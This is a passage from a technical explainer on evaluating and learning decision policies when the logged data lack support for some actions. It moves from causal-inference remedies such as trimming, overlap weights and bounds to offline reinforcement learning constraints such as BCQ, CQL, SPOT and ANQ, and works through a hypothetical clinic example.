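The clinic has three separate groups instead of a smooth range of scores, which makes the variances easier to compare directly. The variance for the difference between the drugs is 0.0080v with mild patients alone and 0.0129v with moderate patients included, so dropping the moderate patients gives a more precise answer even though it discards 400 people.

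### Truncation and overlap weights

*Truncation* keeps every case but replaces scores below α with α, so that no patient on B has a weight above 1/α. At α = 0.1, the weight of a moderate patient on B falls from 20 to 10, and the self-normalised estimate becomes

(200 × 2 + 12 × 10) / (250 × 2 + 20 × 10) = 520/700 = 0.743

Liu and colleagues describe truncation as a way to reduce variance while still estimating an average for the whole population. Truncation biases that estimate because it in effect multiplies each low-scoring patient's contribution by e/α, which gives moderate patients half weight and severe patients none. The estimate of 0.743 is meant to describe all 1,000 patients, but it is above their maximum possible recovery rate of 0.74. It is also 3 percentage points too high for mild and moderate patients together, because it undercounts moderate patients, who recover less often.

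Some methods lower the threshold as the sample grows, so that the bias eventually disappears. Liu and colleagues note that this works only for random violations. With a much larger log, the clinic could set α below 0.05 and get back to 0.711, but severe patients would still contribute nothing. *Investigating Targeting Strategies and Truncation in TMLE for the Average Treatment Effect* (2026) compares such thresholds in simulations and notes that even the stability of fixed truncation rules is not fully understood.

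*Overlap weights* avoid the choice of a threshold. Each patient counts in proportion to

e(1 − e)

which is largest at a score of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Crump and colleagues arrive at this formula by solving the same variance problem but allowing patients to count fractionally. In practice, each patient on B gets weight 1 − e and each patient on A gets weight e, so nobody's weight exceeds 1. If the scores come from a logistic regression, the weighted groups also have exactly equal averages on every variable in the model.

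The estimate describes patients about whom doctors were undecided. Matsouaka and Zhou (2020), in *Causal inference in absence of positivity*, call this the population in *clinical equipoise*. It resembles the group doctors would be willing to enter in a randomised trial. In the clinic, the estimate is 0.774, and mild patients make up 87% of the weighted population. This population is harder to describe than a trimmed one because most patients are included with partial weight.

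| Remedy | Weight of a mild patient | Moderate | Severe | Recovery rate on B | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming at 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 2.5 |
| Trimming at 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.711 | 5.1 |
| Truncation at 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.743 | 3.6 |
| Overlap weights | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.774 | 2.6 |

The estimates differ only because the methods give moderate patients different weights. Severe patients have zero weight in every row, so none of the estimates apply to them.

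### Shifting propensities instead of fixing the action

An analyst can also keep all the patients and change the policy. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, review a method that multiplies every patient's odds of treatment by a chosen number δ. A patient with score e then gets B with probability

q = δe / (δe + 1 − e)

The question becomes what would happen if doctors prescribed B more readily than they do now. With δ = 2, the probability of receiving B rises from 0.5 to 0.67 for mild patients and from 0.05 to 0.095 for moderate ones, and it stays at 0 for severe ones. Positivity is no longer necessary, because a propensity score of 0 or 1 stays the same. For δ above 1, the importance weight of a patient on B is δ/(δe + 1 − e), which never exceeds δ, so a moderate patient on B has a weight of 1.9 instead of 20.

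This is often closer to what a real programme can do. Bonvini and colleagues give the example of therapy for people on probation, where an authority can hardly force everyone to attend but could raise the odds of attendance by paying for transport.

*Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues, 2023) uses the idea to learn policies. Its algorithm lets δ vary with the patient's characteristics and searches for the values that lead to the best outcomes. The resulting policy never prescribes a drug that similar patients had no chance of getting, provided that their estimated chance is also zero. The logistic regression in the previous section instead gave severe patients a score of 0.003, which δ = 1,000 turns into a 75% chance of B. In practice, δ therefore needs a limit too.

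### Is the narrower question worth answering?

The main objection to trimming is that it changes the target population and may remove the cases that prompted the study. If the clinic wants to know whether to start giving B to severe patients, a recovery rate for mild patients doesn't help much. In the job-training data, the optimal rule dropped 56 of the 185 trainees, although most researchers who used the data wanted to know the programme's effect on trainees.

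Changing the population can also distort comparisons. *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) defines a trimmed curve that shows, for each dose, the average outcome among patients for whom that dose is supported. The patients included may differ from dose to dose, so part of the curve's shape can come from those differences rather than the drug's effect. Matsouaka and Zhou note that thresholds for trimming and truncation vary widely and are often arbitrary, which allows cherry-picking. Crump and colleagues' rule reduces that risk because it sets the cut-off without using outcomes.

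Defenders of trimming reply that a precise answer to a clearly stated, narrower question is better than an unstable answer to the original one. Crump and colleagues recommend reporting both answers so readers can see what the data establish. Matsouaka and Zhou argue that the excluded people were often not candidates for the treatment. In a study of breastfeeding, for example, they consider the effect on infants whose mothers cannot breastfeed irrelevant.

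The reply is persuasive when the gap reflects a permanent limit of that kind, but weaker when the proposed policy would change the habit that created the gap, as "B for everyone" would. Still, the clinic has no estimate for severe patients, not even an unstable one. Whether to drop moderate patients is less clear. Their 60% recovery rate has a standard error of 11 points, which is imprecise but still informative, and reporting 0.711 alongside 0.80 preserves that information.

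### From a trimmed analysis to a deployed policy

These methods were designed to estimate averages, so applying them to a policy that makes decisions is an analogy. The variance argument for the 0.1 rule does not show whether any single decision is safe.

For a policy, the equivalent of trimming is to make no recommendation when a patient's score is outside the permitted range and to hand the case to a doctor. Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020) make this connection explicitly for models that recommend treatments, in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, include such a rule in a framework that they apply to heart-failure patients with kidney injury. They argue that the data can't show how the excluded patients would do on the other treatment, and that doctors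 rarely need advice about patients whom they always treat the same way. The second reason assumes that doctors treat these patients the same way because they know what works, not out of habit or to save money.

An analyst can ignore trimmed patients, but someone must still treat them. The value of a policy that abstains therefore includes the results of whoever takes over. If the clinic's policy gives B to mild and moderate patients and hands severe ones to doctors who continue to prescribe A, the overall recovery rate is

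0.64 + 0.1 × r(severe, A)

The log contains the data for the last term, because all 100 severe patients took A. Handing these patients over to the doctors therefore means that a result can be estimated for all 1,000 patients, as long as the doctors keep treating severe cases as before.

The drawback is that the policy doesn't help the patients it hands over to doctors. With a threshold of 0.1, half of all visits would go back to doctors, and the clinic would have to keep enough doctors available. Gutman and colleagues advise checking whether vulnerable groups have unusually extreme scores, since those groups could get more or fewer recommendations than everyone else.

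A low propensity score can also be a poor reason to abstain. Jesson and colleagues built a test from images of handwritten digits with simulated treatments and outcomes. Half the images were nines, and although only one nine in nine was treated, the data still held twice as many treated nines as treated examples of most other digits. Trimming by propensity score could reject nines, the digit with the most data, and so do worse than abstaining at random. Abstaining when different versions of a neural network disagreed about the treatment effect worked better. On a benchmark based on a programme for infants, Jesson and colleagues removed the children of unmarried mothers from the training data and had each method reject half of the test cases. One model's error on the remaining cases was 2.3 with propensity trimming, no better than with random rejection, and 1.3 with the disagreement rule.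 The disagreement rule works only if the versions disagree where data are missing.

Abstention can also be used when the better treatment is uncertain. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) find a set of policies that perform almost equally well and abstain on some of the cases where those policies disagree. Their method assumes strict overlap, so it does not identify patients for whom one treatment has no data.

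Limiting how far the policy may depart from the data is the analogue of truncation. Suppose the clinic requires that π(a|s) never exceed 10 times β(a|s) when the policy chooses B, and gives A otherwise. Mild patients can all get B, moderate ones can get it at most half the time, and severe ones never can. Out of 1,000 patients, 500 mild and 200 moderate ones would then take B, and 74.3% of them would recover. This matches the truncated estimate, which was biased for "B for everyone" but is correct for patients who get B under the capped policy. Unlike truncation, which changes only the calculation, the cap changes what patients receive, and here it would leave the treatment of moderate patients to a coin toss. Some training methods for language models also cap importance weights, but to control updates to the model.

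## Testing for extrapolation and bounding what the data cannot say

Trimming, truncation and overlap weights all leave the recovery rate of severe patients on B unknown. A fitted model will still produce an estimate, but the three models described earlier gave 36%, 40% and 60%. An analyst can check whether an estimate is an extrapolation by looking at where the case lies relative to the data. The analyst can also replace the estimate with a range that holds under a stated assumption.

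### The convex hull and the distance check

In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), King and Zeng propose two geometric checks that need only the characteristics of the cases, not their outcomes or a model of those outcomes.

One check uses the *convex hull* of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every point. With one variable, it is the range from the minimum to the maximum. With two, it is the polygon a rubber band would form around the points. A prediction for a point inside the hull counts as interpolation, and one for a point outside it counts as extrapolation. If we score severity as 0, 1 and 2, the clinic's patients on B range from 0 to 1, so a severe patient, with a score of 2, lies outside the hull.

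Computing the hull itself is impractical with more than about eight or nine variables, because the number of faces grows too fast. King and Zeng avoid this by testing each point directly. A point x is inside the hull exactly when it is a weighted average of the data points:

x = Σ cᵢxᵢ, with every cᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ cᵢ = 1

Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can determine within seconds whether such weights exist.

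The hull can still contain empty areas. If doctors had given B to mild and severe patients but never to moderate ones, moderate patients would be inside the hull even though none of them had received B. King and Zeng therefore add a distance check. They take the difference between two cases on each variable, divide it by that variable's range, and average the results. A distance of 0.3 means that the two cases differ, on average, by 30% of a variable's range. As a rule of thumb, they count the share of cases in the data that are closer to the new case than the typical distance between two cases in the data.

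King and Zeng applied both checks to a data set that political scientists had used to study the effects of democracy. The hypothetical case of Hungary becoming a full democracy in 1989 was inside the hull, with about a quarter of the data nearby. The case of Saudi Arabia becoming one in 1996 was outside, with almost no data nearby. They then switched every autocracy in the data to a full democracy and every full democracy to an autocracy. Only 28.4% of the 5,814 resulting cases were inside the hull.

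### Why distance matters

King and Zeng also prove that models have more room to disagree further from the data. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that give the same prediction at a point x* in the middle of the data. Suppose that neither prediction can change by more than a fixed amount, L₁ or L₂, per unit of distance. Mathematicians call this limit on the rate of change a *Lipschitz condition*. At a new point x, each model has moved away from the shared prediction by at most its own limit times the distance, so

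|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × distance from x to x*

This is only an upper limit. In the clinic, the straight line and the logistic regression agree on moderate patients, who are one unit away from severe ones. The line has a slope of 0.2 and the logistic curve is never steeper than about 0.245, so their predictions for severe patients could differ by up to 45 percentage points, but they actually differ by 4. Two models can also agree and both be wrong, since B might harm severe patients in a way that neither model captures.

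### The dispute over the checks

Sambanis and Michaelides, in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference* (2009), argue that the checks are too severe. They simulated experiments that assigned treatment at random, so the treated and untreated groups came from the same population. The checks still flagged many cases as extrapolations, and flagged more as the number of variables grew or the sample shrank. On this view, a warning indicates sparse data but is not reliable evidence that an estimate is biased.

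King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, reply that the checks should behave this way. They reran the simulations and found that the average distance from a case to its nearest counterpart in the other group also grew with more variables and fewer cases. With ten variables, a thousand cases can cover very few of the possible combinations of values. They also object to counting a point as supported because an assumed population could have produced it. A normal distribution can produce any number, so by that standard nothing would be an extrapolation.

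Much of the disagreement is about what the check is for. In a randomised experiment, every patient had a known chance of receiving each treatment, so a simple comparison of averages is unbiased however sparse the data, and a convex hull warning can be ignored. But predicting how one unusual patient would respond requires extrapolating from dissimilar patients, so the warning is justified in that case.

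### Inputs with hundreds of dimensions

For the inputs of most modern AI systems, the hull check gives the same answer every time. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the hull of the existing data. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point is likely to be inside the hull only if the number of data points exceeds roughly

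2^(d/2) / d

For d = 100 that is about 11 trillion points.

Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and passed the images through a trained neural network that represents each one as 512 numbers. When they kept 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the test images were inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and to 1% with 30.

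If images vary in only a few ways, that helps only when the variation is along straight lines. In one simulation, the data lay on a curved one-dimensional path, and the amount of data needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the path passed through. Two-dimensional plots can also mislead. Eight popular visualisation methods produced plots of a high-dimensional cube's corners in which many corners appeared to be surrounded by other points, although each corner is outside the hull of the others.

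Neural networks nevertheless classify such test images well, so being outside the hull is a poor predictor of error. This does not make extrapolation safe for a policy, because the test images come from the same source as the training images and have known labels, whereas the clinic has no outcomes for severe patients on B. The hull check is still useful for a policy that uses a few numerical measurements, but for images or a network's internal representations it would flag ordinary inputs as well as unusual ones.

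### Bounds without a model

An analyst can work out the range of values the missing quantity might take instead of asking whether a prediction is an extrapolation. Mild and moderate patients contribute 0.64 to the value of "B for everyone" and severe patients contribute between 0 and 0.1, so the value lies between 0.64 and 0.74, sampling error aside. Economists call these limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who published them in 1990. Their width is the share of the target policy's choices without support, multiplied by the range of possible outcomes. Unlike trimming, this approach keeps the original policy and all 1,000 patients.

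The interval is useful in the clinic because the policy takes unsupported actions for only a tenth of the patients. If it did so in 80% of cases, the interval would be 0.8 wide and nearly useless.

### Bounds from smoothness

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow the interval by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. More precisely, the average outcome of an action can change by at most L per unit of distance between cases:

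|r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| ≤ L × d(s, s′)

Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the part of the policy's value that comes from supported cases, for example by importance weighting.
2. For each unsupported case, use every supported case to calculate how high and how low the outcome could be, and keep the tightest limits.
3. Add the averages of these limits to the supported part.

Suppose L = 0.2 in the clinic. Moderate patients recover 60% of the time on B and are one unit away from severe patients, so the severe rate must be within 0.2 of 0.6, between 0.4 and 0.8. Mild patients recover 80% of the time and are two units away, so the severe rate must also be between 0.4 and 1.2. Both ranges allow only rates between 0.4 and 0.8, so the policy's value is between 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 and 0.64 + 0.08 = 0.72.

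This calculation can be written as an optimisation problem with a constraint for every pair of cases. Khan and colleagues prove that the constraints between two unsupported cases are redundant, because any limit that passes through a second unsupported case is looser than the direct one. The simple formula in step 2 therefore gives the exact answer. They also show that the formula's interval converges to the tightest one that the smoothness assumption allows.

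The same method works with other assumptions. If the clinic assumes only that sicker patients never do better on B than less sick ones, the rate for severe patients on B can't exceed 0.6, and the policy's value is between 0.64 and 0.70.

### Choosing L

The result depends on L:

| L | Severe recovery rate on B | Value of "B for everyone" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Contradicts the observed rates | None |
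| 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.68 to 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.66 to 0.74 |
| 0.6 or more | 0 to 1 | 0.64 to 0.74 |

The observed recovery rate falls from 80% to 60% over one unit of severity, so L must be at least 0.2 if those rates are exact. They are uncertain because the data include only 20 moderate patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −0.02 to 0.42.

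We can't confirm from the log that a given value of L is large enough. If B damaged the kidneys of severe patients and only 10% of them recovered, L would have to be at least 0.5, but the log would be the same. Khan and colleagues therefore describe the steepest slope in the supported region as only a lower limit on L, and write that choosing any value above it is a subjective judgement about the problem.

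They advise finding the largest L at which the policy still meets a given standard, then asking whether the true L could be larger, rather than committing to one value in advance. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* takes a similar approach and puts L in context by computing the slopes between pairs of cases in the supported region and using a high percentile of them as a guide. In a simulated example, raising the guide from the 80th to the 95th percentile increased L from about 5 to 14, and the intervals then reliably contained the true effect in the excluded group. The guide makes the choice of L less arbitrary, but all the slopes still come from cases with support.

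### Adding sampling error

The intervals so far treat the rates of 80% and 60% as exact. Moderate patients make up 40% of visits, and their recovery rate on B has a standard error of 11 percentage points. They alone therefore make the policy's value uncertain by

1.96 × 0.4 × 0.11 ≈ 0.09

in either direction. The missing severe patients add only 0.05 in either direction, even with no smoothness assumption, so thin support can cost more than absent support. Including both sources of uncertainty widens the interval from 0.64–0.74 to about 0.55–0.83. More visits would reduce the sampling error but not the gap, and the two would be about equal at 3,000 visits.

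Smoothness assumptions can make a bound depend more on thin data. At L = 0.2, the upper limit of 0.72 uses the moderate patients' rate twice, once for those patients and once as the starting point for severe patients. Its sampling error is therefore about ±0.11 rather than ±0.09.

Khan and colleagues don't provide confidence intervals for their smoothness bounds because the estimates converge too slowly for the usual methods. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) provide them for theirs in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*. They mark out a region with plenty of data and apply smoothness bounds to everything outside it, including cases with a little data. Each outside case gets its limits from a single point near the closest edge of the region. This makes the interval wider than the tightest possible one but allows standard statistical theory to apply.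 *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) makes a similar trade-off by replacing abrupt cut-offs with smooth curves. The smoothed bounds are slightly wider and never exclude values that the original bounds allow.

In the clinic, an analyst could treat moderate patients as unsupported too and extrapolate only from mild patients. With L = 0.2, the policy's value would be between 0.68 and 0.90. The sampling error in each limit would be at most about ±0.05, but the result for half of all patients would depend on the smoothness assumption.

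Koo and colleagues applied their method to pesticide exposure among women in California's Salinas Valley. Exposures to several classes of pesticide were closely correlated, so a policy that reduced some but not others would create combinations that hardly occurred in the data. Their analysis and one that assumed positivity reached different conclusions about whether such a policy would affect the risk of high blood pressure. In simulations, their confidence intervals contained the true value at least as often as intended, while those of the standard method contained it less often than intended.

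### Tests with known answers

Khan and colleagues tested their bounds on two real data sets, modified so they could check the answers. One contains 1,299 yeast proteins, each with eight measurements and one of four class labels. They turned classification into a decision problem, where the action is to guess a class and a correct guess scores 1. The target policy sampled its guess from a logistic regression's class probabilities. The behaviour policy used the same probabilities but never guessed a class whose probability was below 0.05.

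They drew 10,000 samples of each size and counted how often the interval contained the target policy's true value, with a tolerance of 0.01:

| L | 1,000 cases | 5,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| No smoothness assumption | 75% | 96% | 99% |

With 1,000 cases, even the bounds without a smoothness assumption missed the true value a quarter of the time. The assumption they do make holds by construction, so these misses come from leaving out sampling error. A small sample can also fail to reveal that L is too low. L = 2 looked plausible with 5,000 cases, but with 10,000 the fitted model was usually steeper than L allowed, and the method then returned no interval.

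The other data set records which news articles visitors to Yahoo's front page saw and whether they clicked. Yahoo had chosen the articles at random, so the value of any policy could be estimated directly. Khan and colleagues discarded records to imitate a more selective policy, which showed some articles only to users who scored high on one characteristic. They used the remaining 10,086 records to evaluate policies that showed those articles to more users. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data points lacked support, depending on the policy.

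A fitted model overestimated the click rates of these policies. With L = 1, the smoothness bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than the bounds without a smoothness assumption. The difference is this large partly because the wider bounds allow for every unsupported article to get a click, on a site where Khan and colleagues use 4.5% as an example of a target click rate. For larger values of L, the smoothness bounds consistently overlapped the 95% confidence intervals from the original random data.

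### Approving a policy on its worst case

Given a lower bound, a simple rule for deployment is to approve a policy only if its worst case is acceptable. Suppose that 35 of the clinic's 100 severe patients recovered on A. Their worst-case recovery rate on B is 0.6 − L when L is between 0.2 and 0.6, so B is at least as good as A if L is at most 0.25. The clinic's doctors can then discuss whether recovery on B might fall by more than 25 percentage points between moderate and severe illness. This question is more concrete than whether a model extrapolates well, but the uncertainty in the moderate patients' rate would still make approval hard to justify.

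Checking the worst case for severe patients separately also matters. At L = 0.4, the overall value is at least 0.66, which may look acceptable, but severe patients' recovery rate could have fallen from 35% to 20%. Pessimistic value estimates in offline reinforcement learning are similar to these lower bounds and build the same caution into training.

Applying this rule to AI policies requires a meaningful measure of distance. Even in the clinic, scoring severity as 0, 1 and 2 assumes that moderate illness is as far from severe as from mild. If the scores were 0, 1 and 4, L = 0.2 would no longer restrict the severe rate, and the interval would return to 0.64–0.74. Measuring distance is much harder for text, because changing one word can reverse which response is right.

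Khan and colleagues warn that when inputs are high-dimensional, most points are far from each other, which makes smoothness bounds loose. They also prove that, in the worst case, the mean squared error in estimating the bound shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the number of cases and d the number of variables. Halving the typical error can therefore take 2^(d+2) times as much data, which is 8 times as much for one variable, about 1,000 times for the eight variables in the yeast data and about 5 × 10³⁰ times for a hundred. For systems that work with images or text, approval based on a worst-case bound is so far only an analogy. It would require a low-dimensional description of the inputs in which a limit on L is defensible.

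## Keeping a policy inside its data in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning deals with unsupported actions while an algorithm is still fitting the policy, whereas a worst-case bound can help someone decide whether to approve a policy already chosen. The algorithm learns from a fixed log, in which each step consists of a *state* (the situation), an action, a reward and the next state. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the field's preference for pessimistic methods to the usual plan of deploying the finished policy directly, with no chance for it to learn from its mistakes.

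### How one bad estimate spreads

Most methods learn a function Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1. The *Bellman update* computes the value of a recorded step from the reward r and the value of the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over every available action a′, including actions that nobody ever took in s′.

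Suppose treatment at the clinic can take two visits, and γ is 0.9. At the second visit, doctors always prescribed drug A, which brought a reward of 1. The fitted model has no data on drug B at that visit and extrapolates a value of 10 for it. At the first visit, doctors used both drugs. B ended the treatment with a reward of 2, while A led to the second visit with no immediate reward.

| | Recorded actions only | With the mistaken 10 |
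|---|---|---|
| Best value at the second visit | 1 | 10 |
| Value of A at the first visit | 0.9 | 9 |
| Value of B at the first visit | 2 | 2 |
| Choice at the first visit | B | A |

The mistake is about one unseen action at the second visit, but it reverses the choice at the first visit, where the data include both drugs. A step leading to the first visit would then get a value of 8.1 instead of 1.8. More data of the same kind won't correct it, because no recorded step includes B at the second visit.

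In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) use the term *extrapolation error* for errors in the estimated values of actions missing from the data. These errors can cause harm even if they average zero, because the algorithm uses the highest estimate, which is likely to be too high. If ten unseen actions are all worth 0, and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 1.5. An online algorithm would try the overrated action, get a disappointing reward and lower its estimate, but an offline algorithm can't make this correction because it collects no new data.

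Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, two copies of the same algorithm learned at the same time from the same data, but only one controlled the robot and collected the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the algorithm learned from a million steps of data from an expert policy and soon abandoned the expert's actions for others whose value it overestimated. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, found the same pattern with a simulated running robot. The learned policy's actual returns were negative while its estimated values were enormous, and a larger data set did not fix this.

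### Four kinds of remedy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, groups the remedies into behaviour constraints, pessimism and learning only from recorded actions. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also separate two kinds of behaviour constraint, which gives four remedies in all:

- A *density constraint* keeps the policy's probabilities close to those of the behaviour policy: D(π, β) ≤ d. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over actions of π(a|s) × log(π(a|s)/β(a|s)).
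- A *support constraint* limits the maximum in the Bellman update to actions in the ε-support, {a′ : β(a′|s′) > ε}. Researchers have since applied the same restricted maximum to language models.
- A *sample constraint* limits the maximum to actions that the log contains for that state, {a′ : (s′, a′) is in the log}.
- *Pessimism* leaves all actions available but lowers the estimated values of those with little data.

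In the two-visit example, a support or sample constraint removes B from the second visit. The value of A at the first visit falls back to 0.9, and the policy correctly chooses B there.

### From BCQ to SPOT

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), introduced by Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions. In each state, the model generates n actions, a second network adjusts each by at most Φ, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, this is *behaviour cloning*, which copies the data, while with a very large n and Φ it becomes ordinary Q-learning. In tests on simulated robots, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy in every task, including one where the demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time.

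Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that a simplified version, which stores a separate value for each state and action, does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the log. The proof requires an environment in which an action taken in a given state always has the same result, so one recorded example shows what the action does there. A drug can affect similar patients differently, so estimating its effect may take hundreds of examples.

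Kumar and colleagues' method, BEAR, uses a support constraint. They justify it with a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one:

average shortfall ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² × C × δ + g/(1 − γ)

Here δ is the error in a single update, averaged over the data. C measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the states in the data, and g is the value lost in one step by ruling out good actions. Raising ε reduces C but increases g. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies C × δ by 9,900 and g by 100, so small errors can have a large effect over long sequences. BEAR compares small samples of actions from the policy and the data instead of computing β directly. Wu and colleagues object that this comparison approximates a support constraint only because of a property that researchers found by experiment.

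Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turned to pessimism. Their method, CQL, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

c × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions)

If the model can set each value separately, minimising the total loss gives

Q(s, a) = Bellman target − c × (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

The fraction is the importance weight from the overlap checks. For "B for everyone" with c = 0.01, mild patients on B have a weight of 2, so their value falls from 0.80 to 0.79. Moderate patients on B have a weight of 20, so their value falls from 0.60 to 0.41. The value of A, which the policy never prescribes, rises by 0.01. Individual values can therefore be too high, but the average over the policy's actions is a lower bound on the policy's true value if c is large enough to outweigh sampling error. The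 derivation assumes positivity, meaning that every action has a positive probability in every recorded state. This assumption fails for severe patients on B, where the formula would divide by zero.

SPOT, the method of Wu and colleagues, estimates β with a neural network and adds λ × log β(a|s) to the value of each action the policy considers. Enforcing the threshold in every state is impractical when there are very many states, so SPOT requires only that the average of log β exceed log ε. A policy can meet this requirement and still fall far below the threshold in some states. With a logistic regression's estimates for the clinic's patients (0.50, 0.049 and 0.003), "B for everyone" has an average log β of −2.13, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12. The policy would pass at ε = 0.1, although half the patients get a drug whose estimated probability is below 0.1.

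### Why support is a looser demand than closeness

Suppose the log shows a bad action, worth 0, in 95% of cases and a good one, worth 1, in the other 5%. A few thousand cases are enough to establish which is better. A support constraint with ε = 0.01 lets the policy choose the good action every time. Doing so gives a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3.0, so a density constraint that limits the divergence to 0.5 rules it out. Under that constraint, the policy can choose the good action at most 38% of the time.

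In the 2019 paper, Kumar and colleagues made a related point about a behaviour policy that chooses almost at random. The data it produces are ideal for learning, as in a randomised trial, but a learned policy that must stay close to it has to keep acting nearly at random. Even with only two equally common actions, a policy that always takes the better one has a divergence of 0.69 from the behaviour policy, which is over the limit. Mao and colleagues prove that a density constraint caps how far any policy can improve on the behaviour policy, so a poor behaviour policy limits the learned one even when the log contains excellent actions.

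A density constraint can also be too loose. A limit of 0.5 permits a policy to take an action 10% of the time when its probability in the data is only 0.1%. The result also depends on how distance is measured. *ReFORM* (2026) shows that a KL limit is stricter than a support constraint, while a limit on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, can't enforce support. If doctors gave either 10 or 12 mg of a drug, a policy that always gives 11 mg is only 1 mg away from the data, but nobody in the data received that dose. *LASER* (2026) also notes that distance penalties may fail to prevent unsupported actions or may hold back improvement.

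ReFORM constrains the policy without measuring distance. It trains a model that turns random noise into actions like those in the data, then has the policy choose the noise. As long as the noise stays within its original range, the actions stay within what the model can produce. This keeps the policy within the support of the fitted model, which may differ from the support of the real behaviour policy.

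### Support-only constraints

SPOT's penalty still favours common actions over rare ones inside the support. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows this effect in a grid where a robot must follow a zigzag path to a goal. The behaviour policy takes the correct step less and less often as it nears the goal. A method with a KL penalty learned the same decline from a million recorded steps. SPOT did well while the correct step was fairly common but failed once it became rare.

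Gao and colleagues replace the gradual penalty with a fixed bonus λ, given only if β(a|s) is above ε, so all actions inside the support are treated equally. On nine data sets from simulated walking and running robots, their method averaged 90.9 points, compared with 85.9 for SPOT.

The switch makes errors in β more harmful, because a small error near the threshold can remove the whole bonus. The method did worse in many of the tests when Gao and colleagues estimated β with SPOT's type of network instead of a diffusion model, which captures complicated distributions more accurately. A threshold that is too low lets in actions with unreliable values, and one that is too high can exclude the best action.

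### Neighbourhoods around recorded actions

Mao and colleagues avoid estimating β. Their 2025 method, ANQ, permits any action within a certain distance of a recorded one:

distance from a ≤ ε × exp(−k × A(s, a))

A(s, a) is the *advantage* of the recorded action, meaning how much better it is than average for that state, and k controls how strongly the radius depends on it. Here ε is a distance rather than a probability. The radius is small around good actions, so the policy stays near them, and large around poor ones, so it can search for something better.

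This relies on a smoothness assumption like the one Khan and colleagues used for their bounds, but applied to actions instead of patients. Mao and colleagues prove that the neighbourhoods approximate the true support if the data contain enough actions recorded in the same state. In their result, halving the radius requires at least 2^d times as many actions, where d is the number of action dimensions. For a robot with eight joints, that is at least 256 times as many. However, a log of continuous measurements seldom contains the same state twice.

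They tested the method on D4RL, a standard collection of data sets from simulated robots. Researchers train a policy on a fixed data set and then run it in the simulator, where a score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. The locomotion data come from random, partly trained and expert policies. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot gets a reward only at the end of a maze, and the algorithm has to combine pieces of different recorded routes.

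| Method | Main restriction | Locomotion (15 data sets) | AntMaze (6 data sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Support | 64.5 | 23.8 |
| BEAR | Support | 38.8 | 23.7 |
| CQL | Pessimism | 67.3 | 36.3 |
| IQL | Sample | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| SPOT | Support | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| ANQ | Neighbourhood | 79.6 | 73.6 |

IQL, or implicit Q-learning, estimates the best value among recorded actions without querying unrecorded ones. It did better than SPOT in the mazes but worse on locomotion, so a looser constraint doesn't always produce a better policy. How to classify these methods is also debatable. Kumar and colleagues argued in 2019 that BCQ in effect keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy, and Mao and colleagues classify CQL as a density constraint because its penalty has a similar effect.

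ANQ's lead generally grew when Mao and colleagues mixed more random data into expert data or deleted more of the maze data. But when they made the neighbourhoods too large, the estimated values rose and in some runs diverged, as they do in unconstrained learning.

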